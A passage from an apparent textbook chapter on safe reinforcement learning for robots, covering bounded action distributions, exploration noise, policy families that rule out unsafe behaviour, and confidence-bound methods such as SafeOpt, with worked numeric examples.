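A Gaussian policy gives some probability to every command, however extreme. Clipping commands to a permitted range keeps the robot from executing the extreme ones, but *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) warns that clipping can bias the gradient, because the robot executes a different command from the one the policy drew.

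Clipping can bias the average command, for example if the learner treats the clipped command as though the Gaussian had produced it. Suppose the average is exactly at the upper limit. Clipping moves the higher half of the draws to the limit, where they have no effect on the update to the average, so only the lower half change it. If every command earns the same positive return, the updates push the average down even though no command is better than another.

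A Beta distribution avoids this because it gives no probability to commands outside the range. Its density is proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1), for x between 0 and 1

where α and β are learned shape parameters, and the learner rescales x to the permitted range. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, compared it with a Gaussian on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving a racing car. The Beta policy learned faster and more stably and earned more reward on both. On the driving task, it improved the success rate by 63%.

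A Beta policy may also have the advantage of giving less weight to unusual actions. In a Gaussian policy, an action's weight in the update to the mean is its distance from the mean divided by σ². An action two standard deviations away has a weight of 2 when σ is 1, but 20 when σ is 0.1. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) identifies this excessive weight on rare actions as a cause of failed updates, and finds that a Beta policy weights its samples more evenly.

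*Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) found that neither a Beta policy nor a Gaussian with bounded output reliably outperformed an ordinary Gaussian. Training with the Beta policy tended to produce numerical errors when updates were large, which may have ended some runs early. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns of numerical problems near the edges of the action range, and notes that Gaussians squashed into that range by a tanh function remain common for this reason.

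Clipping and a Beta distribution rule out the same commands, so the choice between them affects learning more than safety. Neither is enough when the safe range depends on the situation. For example, a robot arm moving at a speed that is harmless in an empty room can injure somebody standing next to it.

### How much noise to use

Many methods learn σ along with the average command. In REINFORCE, the gradient with respect to log σ is

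(a − μ)²/σ² − 1

A good return widens the noise if the action was more than one standard deviation from the policy's average action, and narrows it if the action was closer. If the objective also penalises accidents, an accident after an action far from the average narrows the noise too.

Deisenroth and colleagues report that many algorithms reduce their exploration noise too quickly, so learning can stop before the policy is good. Trust regions that limit the KL divergence between successive policies also slow this reduction in noise.

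Less noise makes each episode safer but less informative. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the variance of the gradient estimate that grows with 1/σ². By this bound, halving the noise scale σ can require four times as many episodes for an equally precise gradient.

Halving σ is still worthwhile in the earlier example. It puts the threshold four standard deviations from the average command, which cuts unsafe steps from 2.3 per episode to 0.003. Even over four times as many episodes, the total number of unsafe steps is about 180 times smaller. If the learner also has to take update steps a quarter as long, as with the smoothing policies described earlier, it needs sixteen times as many episodes, and the total is still about 45 times smaller.

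The trade depends on the average command being well below the threshold. If the average is exactly at the threshold, half of all commands cross it whatever σ is, and extra episodes only add crossings.

### Switching the noise off

After training, engineers often want a deterministic policy, which is more predictable and easier to trace. Switching off the noise gives them one, but the learner has only kept the noisy policy within the limit. Montenegro and colleagues bound the difference in expected cost:

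|J_C(without noise) − J_C(with noise)| ≤ L σ √n

Here n is the number of quantities that receive noise, and L measures how sharply the cost responds to them. For action noise, n is the number of motor commands, and for parameter noise it is the number of parameters. With action noise, L also grows with episode length. For an arm with seven motors and a network of 10,000 parameters, √n is about 2.6 with action noise and 100 with parameter noise. Parameter noise therefore suits policies with few parameters, and action noise suits short episodes with few motors.

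Removing the noise can lower or raise the cost. In the one-decision example, suppose the arm moves fast whenever a noisy command exceeds a threshold. With a cost limit of 0.25, the best average command is below the threshold, so without noise the arm always moves slowly and earns nothing. With a limit of 0.6, the best average is above the threshold, so without noise the arm always moves fast and its cost rises to 1. The bound does not apply here because it assumes that the cost changes smoothly, and this cost jumps at the threshold.

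When the bound applies, a smaller σ narrows the gap but slows learning. Under Montenegro and colleagues' guarantee, halving the permitted error requires roughly 64 to 256 times as much data, depending on how favourable the shape of the objective is. They acknowledge that such low noise may be impractical.

Rozada and colleagues (2025) train a deterministic policy from the start and rely on randomness in the environment for exploration. This avoids the gap, but Montenegro and colleagues point out that some environments have too little randomness. The guarantee for the model-free version is also much weaker, since halving the error could take about 260,000 times as many runs.

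### A rescue robot that tests its experiments first

Parameter noise has a practical advantage for safety. It fixes the entire policy for an episode in advance, so the learner can test that policy in a simulator first. With fresh action noise, a simulator can only test typical behaviour, because the robot will draw different noise when it runs.

In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) tried a form of parameter-based exploration under constraints on a search-and-rescue robot, although Montenegro and colleagues later described the approach as unexplored before their work. The robot drives on tracks and has movable flippers at the front and rear for climbing over obstacles. It had to cross a wooden pallet while driving forward at a constant commanded speed, and its reward was the distance covered in 30 seconds.

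The policy had only six parameters. It set the angles of the front and rear flippers as linear functions of the robot's pitch and the height of the ground ahead. A run was unsafe if the robot tipped over, hit something hard or struck an obstacle with a delicate part such as a sensor.

Pecka and colleagues added a safety constraint to relative entropy policy search, which learns a distribution over parameters and limits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. The constraint required the expected share of safe runs to reach a target, usually 80%. Each update gives every sampled policy a weight proportional to

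exp((R + λS)/η)

where R is the reward and S is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The learner calculates λ, the price of safety, and η, which controls how strongly the weights favour the best samples. For example, with λ = 0.3 and η = 0.1, a safe policy with a reward of 0.7 gets 7.4 times the weight of an unsafe one with a reward of 0.8. The learner then either fits a Gaussian to the weighted samples or draws new policies directly from them.

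Pecka and colleagues began training in a simulator, with 10 to 30 updates of about 150 runs each. The simulator could reject a safe policy but was meant never to accept an unsafe one, so it had to try several values for any influential physical property that was uncertain and use the worst result. The learner then drew policies for the real robot, tested each in the simulator, and ran only those that passed.

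The constraint worked only partly. In the simulated training runs, the share of safe policies was usually below 80%. Drawing directly from the weighted samples worked better than fitting a Gaussian, because the safe policies did not form a simple cluster. One run that started near a very safe policy stayed above the target, but its reward rose very slowly. Without the constraint, the share of safe policies quickly fell to almost zero, but one unconstrained run earned more reward than any constrained run.

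On the real robot, the first ten policies earned an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.80 in simulation. After an update on these results, the next ten averaged 0.85, so the robot exceeded its simulated performance within 20 real runs.

Missing the 80% target did not endanger the robot, because the simulator tested every policy before the robot ran it. The constraint mainly reduced the number of policies that had to be tested. If half of the policies are safe, the learner needs about 20 draws to find ten that pass, but it may need thousands if almost none are safe.

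Pecka and colleagues describe the learning process as safe. But even 20 runs without an accident would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to 14%, so their claim depends mostly on whether the simulator was as conservative as they intended.

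## Policy forms that restrict behaviour before learning starts

The rescue robot's policy had only six parameters, but many of their settings were dangerous, so Pecka and colleagues had to test every policy in a simulator. A designer can instead choose a policy family in which no θ produces a certain kind of dangerous behaviour, so even a noisy gradient or an oversized step can't produce it. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that reinforcement learning research has concentrated on how to search for θ and paid relatively little attention to which policy family to search.

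To build such a family, the designer has to know something about the machine in advance. The restriction also excludes some good policies. The table lists five such forms, roughly in order of how much they guarantee.

| Policy form | What holds during learning | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Movement primitive | The planned motion ends at the goal | Where the goal is |
| Task hierarchy | The learned task cannot override collision avoidance | The arm's geometry and the position of each obstacle |
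| Projection | Every executed action is in a safe set | The safe set in each state |
| Predictive controller | Every plan respects the limits, even in the worst case | A model and a bound on its errors |
| Stable parameterisation | A limited disturbance has a limited effect | A model and a controller that already works |

### Movement primitives

A movement primitive describes a whole motion with a few adjustable weights. In the best-known kind, the dynamic movement primitive, a damped spring pulls the planned position y towards a goal g, while a learned force bends the path:

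acceleration = K(g − y) − D × velocity + z × f(z;θ)

K and D set the stiffness and damping of the spring. z acts as a clock, decaying from 1 towards 0. f is a weighted sum of smooth bumps spread over the motion, with weights θ. After five time constants, z is below 0.01, so the learned force is almost zero and the planned motion ends at g for every θ.

The policy form does not restrict the path to the goal. The learned force shifts the path in proportion to the weights, so if weights θ bend it by 10 cm, weights 3θ bend it by 30 cm, which could make the arm hit someone standing beside it. The real arm reaches the goal g only if its motors can follow the planned motion.

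Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) note in *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* that policy search on robots usually needs hand-designed policy forms with few parameters to learn from few trials. They argue that the usual precautions of starting from a demonstration and making small updates lower the risk of a collision but cannot remove it.

### Ranking collision avoidance above the learned task

One method gives collision avoidance a separate controller that ranks above the learned task. Each task concerns a quantity, such as the distance between the hand and a wall, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes how joint velocities affect that quantity. The system chooses joint velocities that first satisfy the top-ranked tasks as well as possible, then bring each lower task as close to its target as they can without changing the results for the tasks above it. Policy search adjusts only the lowest-ranked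 task, so exploration noise can't override the avoidance task.

For example, an avoidance task might limit the hand's approach speed to twice its distance from the wall, per second. At 10 cm from the wall, the hand may approach at up to 20 cm per second. If the learned policy commands 50 cm per second towards the wall and 30 cm per second along it, the limit reduces the approach speed to 20 cm per second and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. The permitted approach speed falls in proportion to the distance, so the hand never reaches the wall.

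Lundell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a point near an obstacle. They ran ten trials for each set of tasks, with up to 300 attempts per trial:

| Tasks ranked above reaching | Policy parameters | Trials with a collision | Trials that learned to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 747 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Avoiding the obstacle | 747 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
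| Avoiding the obstacle and keeping the hand on a plane | 98 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Four collisions compared with none would be weak evidence on its own, but the result is also what we would expect from the method's design. Avoiding collisions did not improve learning. The third version learned after 84 attempts on average, which Lundell and colleagues attribute to searching a plane instead of three-dimensional space. They also started that version with a noise setting 4,000 times smaller, so searching a plane may not fully explain the result.

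They then used the method on a real arm, with further tasks modelled on how people approach objects. These left only one direction of movement to learn for grasping a box and two for a soft toy. All ten trials with each object succeeded, after an average of 16 attempts for the box and 39 for the toy.

The method requires the positions of the obstacles and a low-level controller that carries out the joint velocities accurately. If no joint velocity satisfies all the top-ranked tasks, the system minimises their total squared violation. An arm with a wall on one side and a person approaching from the other might therefore come too close to both.

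### Projecting actions onto a safe set

A more general method lets the policy propose any action and executes the nearest safe one. Chow and colleagues (2019) used a layer that does this with learned estimates of future cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) instead assumes that the designer knows the safe set, and studies how this projection affects learning.

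An action belongs to the safe set only if it causes no violation now and leaves a way to avoid one at every later step. Suppose a robot arm's hand moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 cm to stop. If a person is 12 cm away, no violation has occurred yet. But another control period of 0.05 seconds at full speed would leave only 7 cm, which is too little to stop in, so the only safe actions are those that start braking now.

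Projection keeps the arm safe for every θ, but a policy-gradient method that ignores it can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose one parameter θ sets both the forward speed and the sideways speed, the safe set limits forward speed to 1, and the reward is

4 × forward speed − (sideways speed)²

At θ = 1.5 the arm moves forward at 1 and sideways at 1.5. Raising θ further changes only the sideways speed, so the true slope of the reward is −3. A learner that ignores the projection adds 4 to the slope for forward speed that the arm never gains, and gets +1. It raises θ until the slope it computes reaches zero at θ = 2, where the reward is 0. The best choice is θ = 1, with a reward of 3.

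Gros and colleagues correct the gradient for a deterministic policy with a matrix M:

∇J = average of ∇π(s;θ) · M(s) · ∇A(s,a)

The last term is the slope of the advantage with respect to the action, at the executed action. Where no limit is active, M changes nothing. At a flat boundary, M removes the part of the policy's change that would cross the boundary and keeps the part along it. In the example, M removes the 4 and leaves the correct slope of −3. At a curved boundary, M also rescales the remaining part.

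If the boundary blocks every direction, M is zero and so is the gradient. This gradient is correct, but it can leave the learner stuck. Suppose the policy sets only a forward speed, with a limit of 1 and a best speed of 0.5. If the policy proposes 1.5, the executed speed is 1, and small changes to the policy don't change that. The gradient from this state is therefore zero and doesn't move the policy toward the better speed.

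A stochastic policy needs a different correction. Projection moves every unsafe draw to the boundary, so a positive share of the probability sits exactly there, and the projected policy no longer has an ordinary density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues show that the learner can avoid the problem by using two different actions in the update:

∇J = average of ∇ log π(drawn action | s;θ) × A(s, executed action)

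The learner treats the projection as part of the environment, which receives the action the policy sampled but responds to the projected one. Keeping the executed action out of the first term also removes the bias caused by clipped commands, described in the previous section.

### What Q-learning needs instead

Projecting the greedy action onto the safe set can give a poor result even when the Q-function is exactly right for every safe action. An agent that takes only safe actions has no data on unsafe ones, so its estimates for them can be badly wrong. Suppose the arm's safe speeds run from 0 to 1. It has correctly learned that a speed of 0.3 has a value of 5 and a speed of 1 has a value of 2, but its network wrongly extrapolates a value of 6 at a speed of 1.5. The greedy action is therefore 1.5, and projection changes it to 1, which has a lower value than 0.3.

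Gros and colleagues recommend searching only the safe actions for the highest value, which gives 0.3. The Q-learning target has to use the same restricted maximum, or false values from outside the safe set will spread to other states. Sarsa doesn't need this change, because every action in its target is already safe.

Finding the safe action with the highest value is easy with a short list of actions and hard with continuous motor commands, as it is for an ordinary greedy policy. Projection, which replaces a policy's proposed action with the nearest safe one, is usually easier to compute, especially when the boundaries of the safe set are flat. For continuous commands, projection therefore suits policy search better than value-function methods.

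Gros and colleagues tested the stochastic version on one simulated system with two state variables. They did not compare it with an uncorrected learner, so the test does not show how much the correction matters in practice.

### Staying safe with very little knowledge

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little a safety layer can know about the machine. In their setting, the state changes at a rate

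f(s) + g(s) × a

where f, the machine's own drift, is completely unknown. The designer knows which directions each action pushes in, and has upper and lower bounds on how hard.

A layer that sees only the current state provably cannot guarantee safety, even with g fully known, because the unknown drift could push the machine out of the safe region faster than the chosen action pulls it back. But a record of the last moment, however short, is enough, because the drift barely changes over such a short time. The layer can start from the motion it has just observed and work out how much to change the action.

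Suppose the hand was just approaching a person at 0.30 metres per second and should now retreat at 0.05, a change of 0.35. If each unit of command changes the velocity by at least 0.5, changing the command by 0.7 is enough, whatever the drift. The layer makes such corrections only near the edge of the safe region and otherwise executes the policy's action.

The conditions are strict. The theory assumes continuous time and may call for larger corrections than real motors can make. The actions must also directly affect every state variable. An arm that takes velocity commands roughly meets this condition, but one driven by motor voltages does not, because a voltage changes the arm's position only through its velocity. The voltage-driven arm cannot reverse instantly, so it needs a prediction of where it will stop.

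### A planner as the policy

In model-predictive control, the controller uses a model at each step to predict the effects of actions and plan a sequence of them. It executes the first action, then plans again from the new state. A robust version requires the plan to keep the system within its limits for every disturbance and model error within stated bounds.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) uses a nonlinear model predictive controller as the policy. The parameters θ are numbers in the controller's model, cost function and constraints, and a policy gradient adjusts them to improve performance on the real machine. The controller determines which actions are safe as part of choosing one, so unlike projection, it doesn't need to be given a safe set.

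This form does not make every θ safe, because θ can change the model that the safety argument relies on. Suppose θ includes the arm's braking rate, and the true rate is 4 metres per second squared. A planner that uses a value of 5 calculates that the arm can stop from 1 metre per second within 10 cm, but the arm needs 12.5 cm. Assuming a higher braking rate also lets the arm work faster, so optimising for reward pushes θ towards unsafe values. Gros and Zanon therefore restrict the updates to θ so that the controller still allows for the model's errors. This works only if the stated bounds on those errors are correct.

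Hard limits also distort exploration. If the best planned action lies on a limit, noise can move it only inwards, so the average explored action differs from the planned one. The standard gradient estimate assumes that exploration is balanced around the planned action. Gros and Zanon derive corrections for the imbalance and a way to generate safe exploratory actions.

### How one gradient step can destabilise a machine

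A machine can also become dangerous by losing stability, so that a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. A simple linear system shows how policy search can cause this:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −kx

Here x is the machine's distance from its target position, x′ is the distance one step later, u is the action, and the gain k is the only policy parameter. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. With control, each step multiplies it by 1.2 − k, so it dies away only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. If x starts at 1 and each step costs x² + u², the total cost is

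J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

The cost has a minimum of 1.95 at k = 0.79 and rises without bound as k approaches 0.2 or 2.2. If learning starts at k = 0.3, the cost is 5.7 and the gradient is about −51. A step size of 0.01 gives k = 0.81, which is almost optimal. A step size of 0.05 gives k = 2.86, and x then changes sign and grows in magnitude by two thirds at each time step, reaching about 160 times its starting value after ten time steps.

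No fixed step size is safe everywhere in the stable range. At k = 0.21 the gradient is about −5,200, so even a step size of 0.01 would move k to about 52.

The steep cost near the edges of the stable range also protects the learner if its steps are small enough. From k = 0.3, any step that lowers the cost ends between 0.30 and 1.74, well inside the stable range. The cost thus acts like the log barrier described earlier, without an added barrier term. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that policy gradients reach the best controller for linear systems with quadratic costs of this kind, even though the problem is generally not convex. Learning has to start from a stable controller because the cost is otherwise infinite and has no gradient.

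Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, point out that the policy gradient in this result never has to be projected back onto the set of stable controllers. They study a stricter requirement, a limit on how much the controlled system can amplify the worst possible disturbance. In the example, with the size of the response measured by x and u together, the amplification is

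√(1 + k²) / (1 − |1.2 − k|)

This is 2.15 at k = 0.79, the gain with the lowest cost, and falls to its minimum of 1.56 at k = 1.2. A limit of 2 would restrict k to between 0.86 and 1.36. But the cost at k = 0.86 is only 1.97 and doesn't rise steeply there, so an ordinary gradient method that starts at 1.2 would pass through 0.86 on its way to 0.79.

Zhang and colleagues propose three policy-optimisation methods for problems with this kind of limit, and prove that two of them automatically keep every controller within the limit. So whether learning stays robust depends on the kind of update as well as its size. Their proofs, like that of Fazel and colleagues, apply to linear systems, but few robots behave linearly outside a small range of movement.

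### Making every parameter value stable

A designer who knows the number 1.2 can remove the danger by changing what the learner adjusts:

k = 1.2 + tanh θ

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so k stays between 0.2 and 2.2 for every θ. Starting from k = 0.3, a step size of 0.05 in θ now gives a stable gain of 0.44 instead of 2.86.

However, a stable controller can still be useless. A step size of 1 would put k so close to 2.2 that x would take about five million steps to shrink by half, and a person standing within the controller's swing would be in danger.

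The restricted form also protects against a badly chosen cost. If the cost includes only effort, u², then k = 0 has zero cost, even though x grows by 20% per step. The best gain in the restricted family is 0.37, which shrinks x by 17% per step. Discounting can also hide instability. At γ = 0.9, a gain of 0.15 has a finite cost even though x grows by 5% per step.

For more complicated machines, the standard way to build such a family is the Youla parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s. As *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) explains, it expresses every stabilising controller of a linear system in terms of a stable system called Q, which has nothing to do with the Q-function. The design has three parts:

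1. A base controller that already stabilises the machine.
2. An observer, which predicts the next measurement from a model. The difference between measurement and prediction is the "surprise".
3. The learned system Q, which turns surprises into an extra command.

In the linear example, the base controller could be u = −0.8x, which multiplies x by 0.4 at each step. Suppose a random disturbance w also pushes x at each step. If the learner adds θx to the command, the multiplier becomes 0.4 + θ, and the machine is unstable for any θ above 0.6. If it adds θ times the last surprise instead, the surprise is simply the last disturbance, because the model predicts everything else. The result is

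x′ = 0.4x + w + θ × (previous w)

The multiplier stays at 0.4 for every θ, so the effect of a disturbance dies away whatever the learner chooses. The learner can still choose badly, since θ = 1,000 would amplify a disturbance a thousandfold before it faded. A good choice is θ = −0.4, which cancels what remains of each disturbance one step after it appears.

### Neural networks that react to surprises

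To learn Q with a neural network, the designer needs a network that is stable for all weights. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with memory, has this property. Its form guarantees **contraction**, which means that two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge exponentially. Its parameters can take any value, so ordinary gradient methods can train it.

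*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) combines this network with a nonlinear version of the Youla parameterisation, so that every policy in the search space gives a contracting closed loop. This guarantee does not depend on the training data or on a well-chosen cost function.

Barbara and colleagues show that every stable Q gives a contracting loop if the system is linear, or if it is nonlinear but the controller sees its full state and has an exact model. The family also contains every controller of the kind they consider that achieves such a loop. They also show that contraction can fail when the system is nonlinear, the controller has to estimate the state, and there are unknown disturbances.

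Their counterexample has a single state variable:

x′ = 0.5|x| + u + w

The observer runs its own copy of this system without w. Because of the absolute value, the command no longer cancels out of the gap between the machine and the observer, so the surprise depends partly on Q's earlier output. This creates a feedback loop. With a constant disturbance of 2 and a Q that reacts strongly, two runs from different starting points never converge.

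The runs do stay within bounds, however. The gap can be at most half its previous size plus 2, so in the long run it cannot exceed 4, whatever Q does. Barbara and colleagues prove more generally that the machine stays within a tube around its undisturbed path, with a width proportional to the largest disturbance. This rules out runaway motion but not a collision, because the tube may be wide enough to include a person.

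The proof assumes that the base controller makes the loop contract and that the observer reproduces the machine exactly when there are no disturbances. Even a small model error can break the guarantee that the loop is stable for every θ. If the true coefficient in the linear example is 1.3 but the observer uses 1.2, each surprise contains a tenth of the previous x, and the loop is stable only for θ between −10 and 5. Barbara and colleagues can restore the guarantee by limiting how strongly Q responds, with a tighter limit for larger possible model errors.

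Their numerical experiments include rewards that do not encourage stability, short training episodes and uncertain systems, and they report that the policies performed well and remained stable. Under these conditions the reward alone gives the least protection against instability, but simulation cannot test whether a real machine stays within the assumed error bounds.

### What a narrow family costs

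Greater uncertainty about the machine leaves fewer policies that are certain to be stable. Suppose the designer knows only that the coefficient in the linear example is within some margin of 1.2. A gain has to be stable for every coefficient in that range. The last column gives the lowest cost available if the true coefficient is 1.2:

| Margin of error | Gains that are always stable | Lowest cost |
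|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.08 |
| 1.0 | None | — |

A moderate margin does not raise the cost here, because the best gain of 0.79 is still available. A margin of 0.8 raises the cost by 7%, and at 1.0 no fixed gain is available.

A similar loss occurs when the family leaves out good policies for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a network that is too small. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) analyse this loss for limits on expected cost in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The duality gap is the difference between the best reward within the limits and the value that a learner finds by replacing the limits with penalties of the right size. They prove that this gap is zero if the learner can choose any policy, rewards are bounded, and some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit.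 As in the patrolling robot example, the right penalties don't always determine which policy the learner should follow.

For a restricted family, let ε measure how badly it can miss. For any policy at all, the family must contain one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. Paternain and colleagues then bound the loss from solving the priced problem within the family by

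(B₀ + ‖λ‖B) × ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ and B are the largest possible sizes of the reward and of the constrained quantities, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the Lagrange multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. A richer policy family has a smaller ε, so a large enough network can make the loss arbitrarily small. The loss grows when meeting a limit requires giving up a lot of reward or when distant consequences matter.

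The formula appears to need one correction. Paternain and colleagues state it for ordinary discounted returns, but their supporting lemma applies to returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which are weighted averages of the reward per step. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake, and every policy in its family has at least a 0.5% chance of making one at each step. At γ = 0.99, its return is 67 instead of 100, a loss of 33. This family has ε = 0.01, so the printed formula would allow a loss of only 1. With the scaled return, the loss is 0.33 and the bound of 1 holds. Small imperfections in the policy family therefore matter more over long tasks than the printed formula suggests.

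Paternain and colleagues show the effect on a small grid, where an agent has to cross from one side to the other by either of two bridges. The shorter route uses the unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. They made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew as the policy became coarser, and with very large groups the agent could not learn to reach the goal.

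A narrow policy family may also contain no policy that satisfies the constraint. During primal-dual training, the multiplier that penalises violations then rises without limit. This can look like a learner that needs more time, so a multiplier that keeps rising is a reason to check the policy family as well as the training settings.

Making the network larger does not always help. Paternain and colleagues point out that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every distribution of actions. The patrolling robot needs to turn left half the time and right half the time when it leaves the centre. The average of those two turns is straight ahead, so if the steering command comes from a single wide Gaussian centred there, the robot will often go nearly straight. A narrow Gaussian centred on one of the turns would almost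 always send it to the same side. A policy that mixes two Gaussians could represent both turns.

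## Testing policy parameters with confidence bounds

If a designer cannot rule out dangerous settings of θ in advance, the learner has to judge whether each candidate policy is safe before running it. Pecka and colleagues used a simulator to do this for the rescue robot. Without a reliable simulator, the learner can build a statistical model from its own runs, estimate how wrong the model might be, and run a policy only if it would be safe even with errors that large.

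### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, in 2015. It treats each policy as a point θ and each run as one noisy measurement at that point. In the original rules, as described in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), the reward is also the safety measure and must never fall below a threshold h. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several separate safety measures, because a robot controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot.

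The learner fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. For every θ, this model gives a mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ), which is small near settings that the robot has tried and larger further away. The lower and upper bounds on the safety measure are

l(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ) and u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ)

where β sets the width of the interval. SafeOpt also needs a smoothness bound L, the most that the safety measure can change per unit of θ. Starting from at least one θ known to be safe, it repeats four steps:

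1. It adds θ′ to the safe set if some θ already in the set satisfies l(θ) − L × |θ − θ′| ≥ h.
2. It lists the safe settings that might be the best, which are those whose upper bound on reward is at least as high as the best lower bound.
3. It lists the safe settings that might enlarge the set. These are the ones that would admit a new setting if the safety measure turned out to equal its upper bound u(θ).
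4. From the two lists together, it runs the setting with the widest interval and updates the model.

SafeOpt therefore uses pessimistic estimates to decide which settings it may run, and optimistic ones to decide which are worth running.

### A robot arm with one speed setting

Suppose the arm has ten speed settings and has to stay at least 10 cm from a post. At the highest speeds it swings along a different path, which takes it further from the post again. The learner doesn't know these distances:

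| Speed setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance (cm) | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 13.8 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |

The designer knows that setting 2 is safe and that the distance changes by at most L = 4 cm per setting.

- A run at setting 2 gives bounds of 18 and 22 cm. Two settings away, the distance is at least 18 − 8 = 10 cm, so settings 1 to 4 are safe.
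- Setting 4 is the furthest from any run, so its interval is the widest and it goes next. Its new bounds are 15 and 17 cm. Since 15 − 4 = 11, setting 5 joins the safe set.
- A run at setting 5 gives bounds of 13 and 15 cm. The lower bound is too low to admit setting 6, but the upper bound would admit it, so the arm runs setting 5 again.
- After several more runs, the bounds at setting 5 are 13.7 and 13.9 cm. Now even the upper bound gives only 9.9 cm at setting 6, so the safe set stops growing.

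If faster movement earns more reward, SafeOpt settles on setting 5. Setting 6 is also safe, but it cannot establish that with L = 4. With L = 3.5, which is still a correct bound, SafeOpt could admit setting 6 and would stop there.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every setting the method runs is safe, and that it eventually comes close to the best reward in the region it can safely reach. That reward may be well below the best among all safe settings. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) adds that SafeOpt can waste runs because it enlarges the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be poor.

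The guarantee applies to the underlying value at each θ, not to every run. This distinction doesn't matter if the noise comes only from a distance sensor. But Berkenkamp and colleagues also count random disturbances and variation in the starting position as noise. A setting with an underlying distance of 11 cm could then bring the arm within 10 cm of the post on some runs.

### Two gains on a quadrotor

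Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The policy had two parameters, one for how strongly the drone corrected its position and one for damping. The researchers deliberately included values in the search range that were certain to cause a crash.

The method started from a stable but poor controller and found a fast, smooth one in 30 tests without running an unsafe setting. In this experiment, a setting was safe if it met a minimum level of performance. A second experiment used a nonlinear controller, also with two parameters. The search again ran only safe settings, while a version without the safety constraint eventually ran an unsafe one.

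Constrained policy optimization, by comparison, used about 3,300 episodes for a single update in one of its simulated tasks. SafeOpt needs so few runs partly because it keeps using every earlier measurement, unlike an on-policy method. It can also search beyond the nearest local optimum. However, the two tasks differ greatly in size, and SafeOpt's small number of runs depends on having few parameters.

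### Why it does not work for a neural network

On the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that changing a parameter by 0.05 to 0.1 could lead to very different performance. Each parameter had a range of 0.7, or 14 intervals of 0.05, so two parameters give 196 combinations of intervals. Six parameters, as on the rescue robot, would give 7.5 million. The number of runs after which SafeOpt guarantees a nearly optimal result grows at least in proportion to the number of settings in the reachable region.

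A network with 10,000 weights has too many possible settings to list. Its smoothness bound would also have to cover the most sensitive combination of weights, so each safe run would establish safety only for a tiny neighbourhood of settings. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods that explicitly maintain a safe set are limited to low-dimensional policies such as PID controllers. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant that avoids the grid of settings, but they recommend it only for a moderately large number of parameters.

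### Crossing an unsafe gap

In the arm example, SafeOpt can never reach settings 9 and 10, because 7 and 8 are unsafe and lie between them and the starting point. GoSafe (Baumann and colleagues, 2021) and its successor GoSafeOpt (Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) use a backup controller to deal with such gaps.

The learner picks a setting outside the known safe set and starts a run. During the run, it compares the machine's state with states from which a safe controller is known to work. If the machine is about to leave the region where that controller can still keep it safe, the controller takes over. If the run finishes without a takeover, the new setting becomes another safe starting point, and the learner explores around it in the usual way.

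The arm could therefore try setting 9 directly. If its hand moved too close to the post, a controller that moves the arm more slowly would take over while there was still room to stop. This approach requires continuous measurements of the state and a fast enough reaction, whereas SafeOpt needs only a safety measurement for each completed run. It also wouldn't help with harm that happens too suddenly for any controller to prevent.

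### Modelling the machine instead of the policy

For SafeOpt, a run at one θ provides little information about a distant θ. But all policies control the same machine, so a learner that models how the machine moves can use data from one run to improve its predictions for every policy. The difficulty of learning then depends more on the machine's states and actions than on the number of policy parameters.

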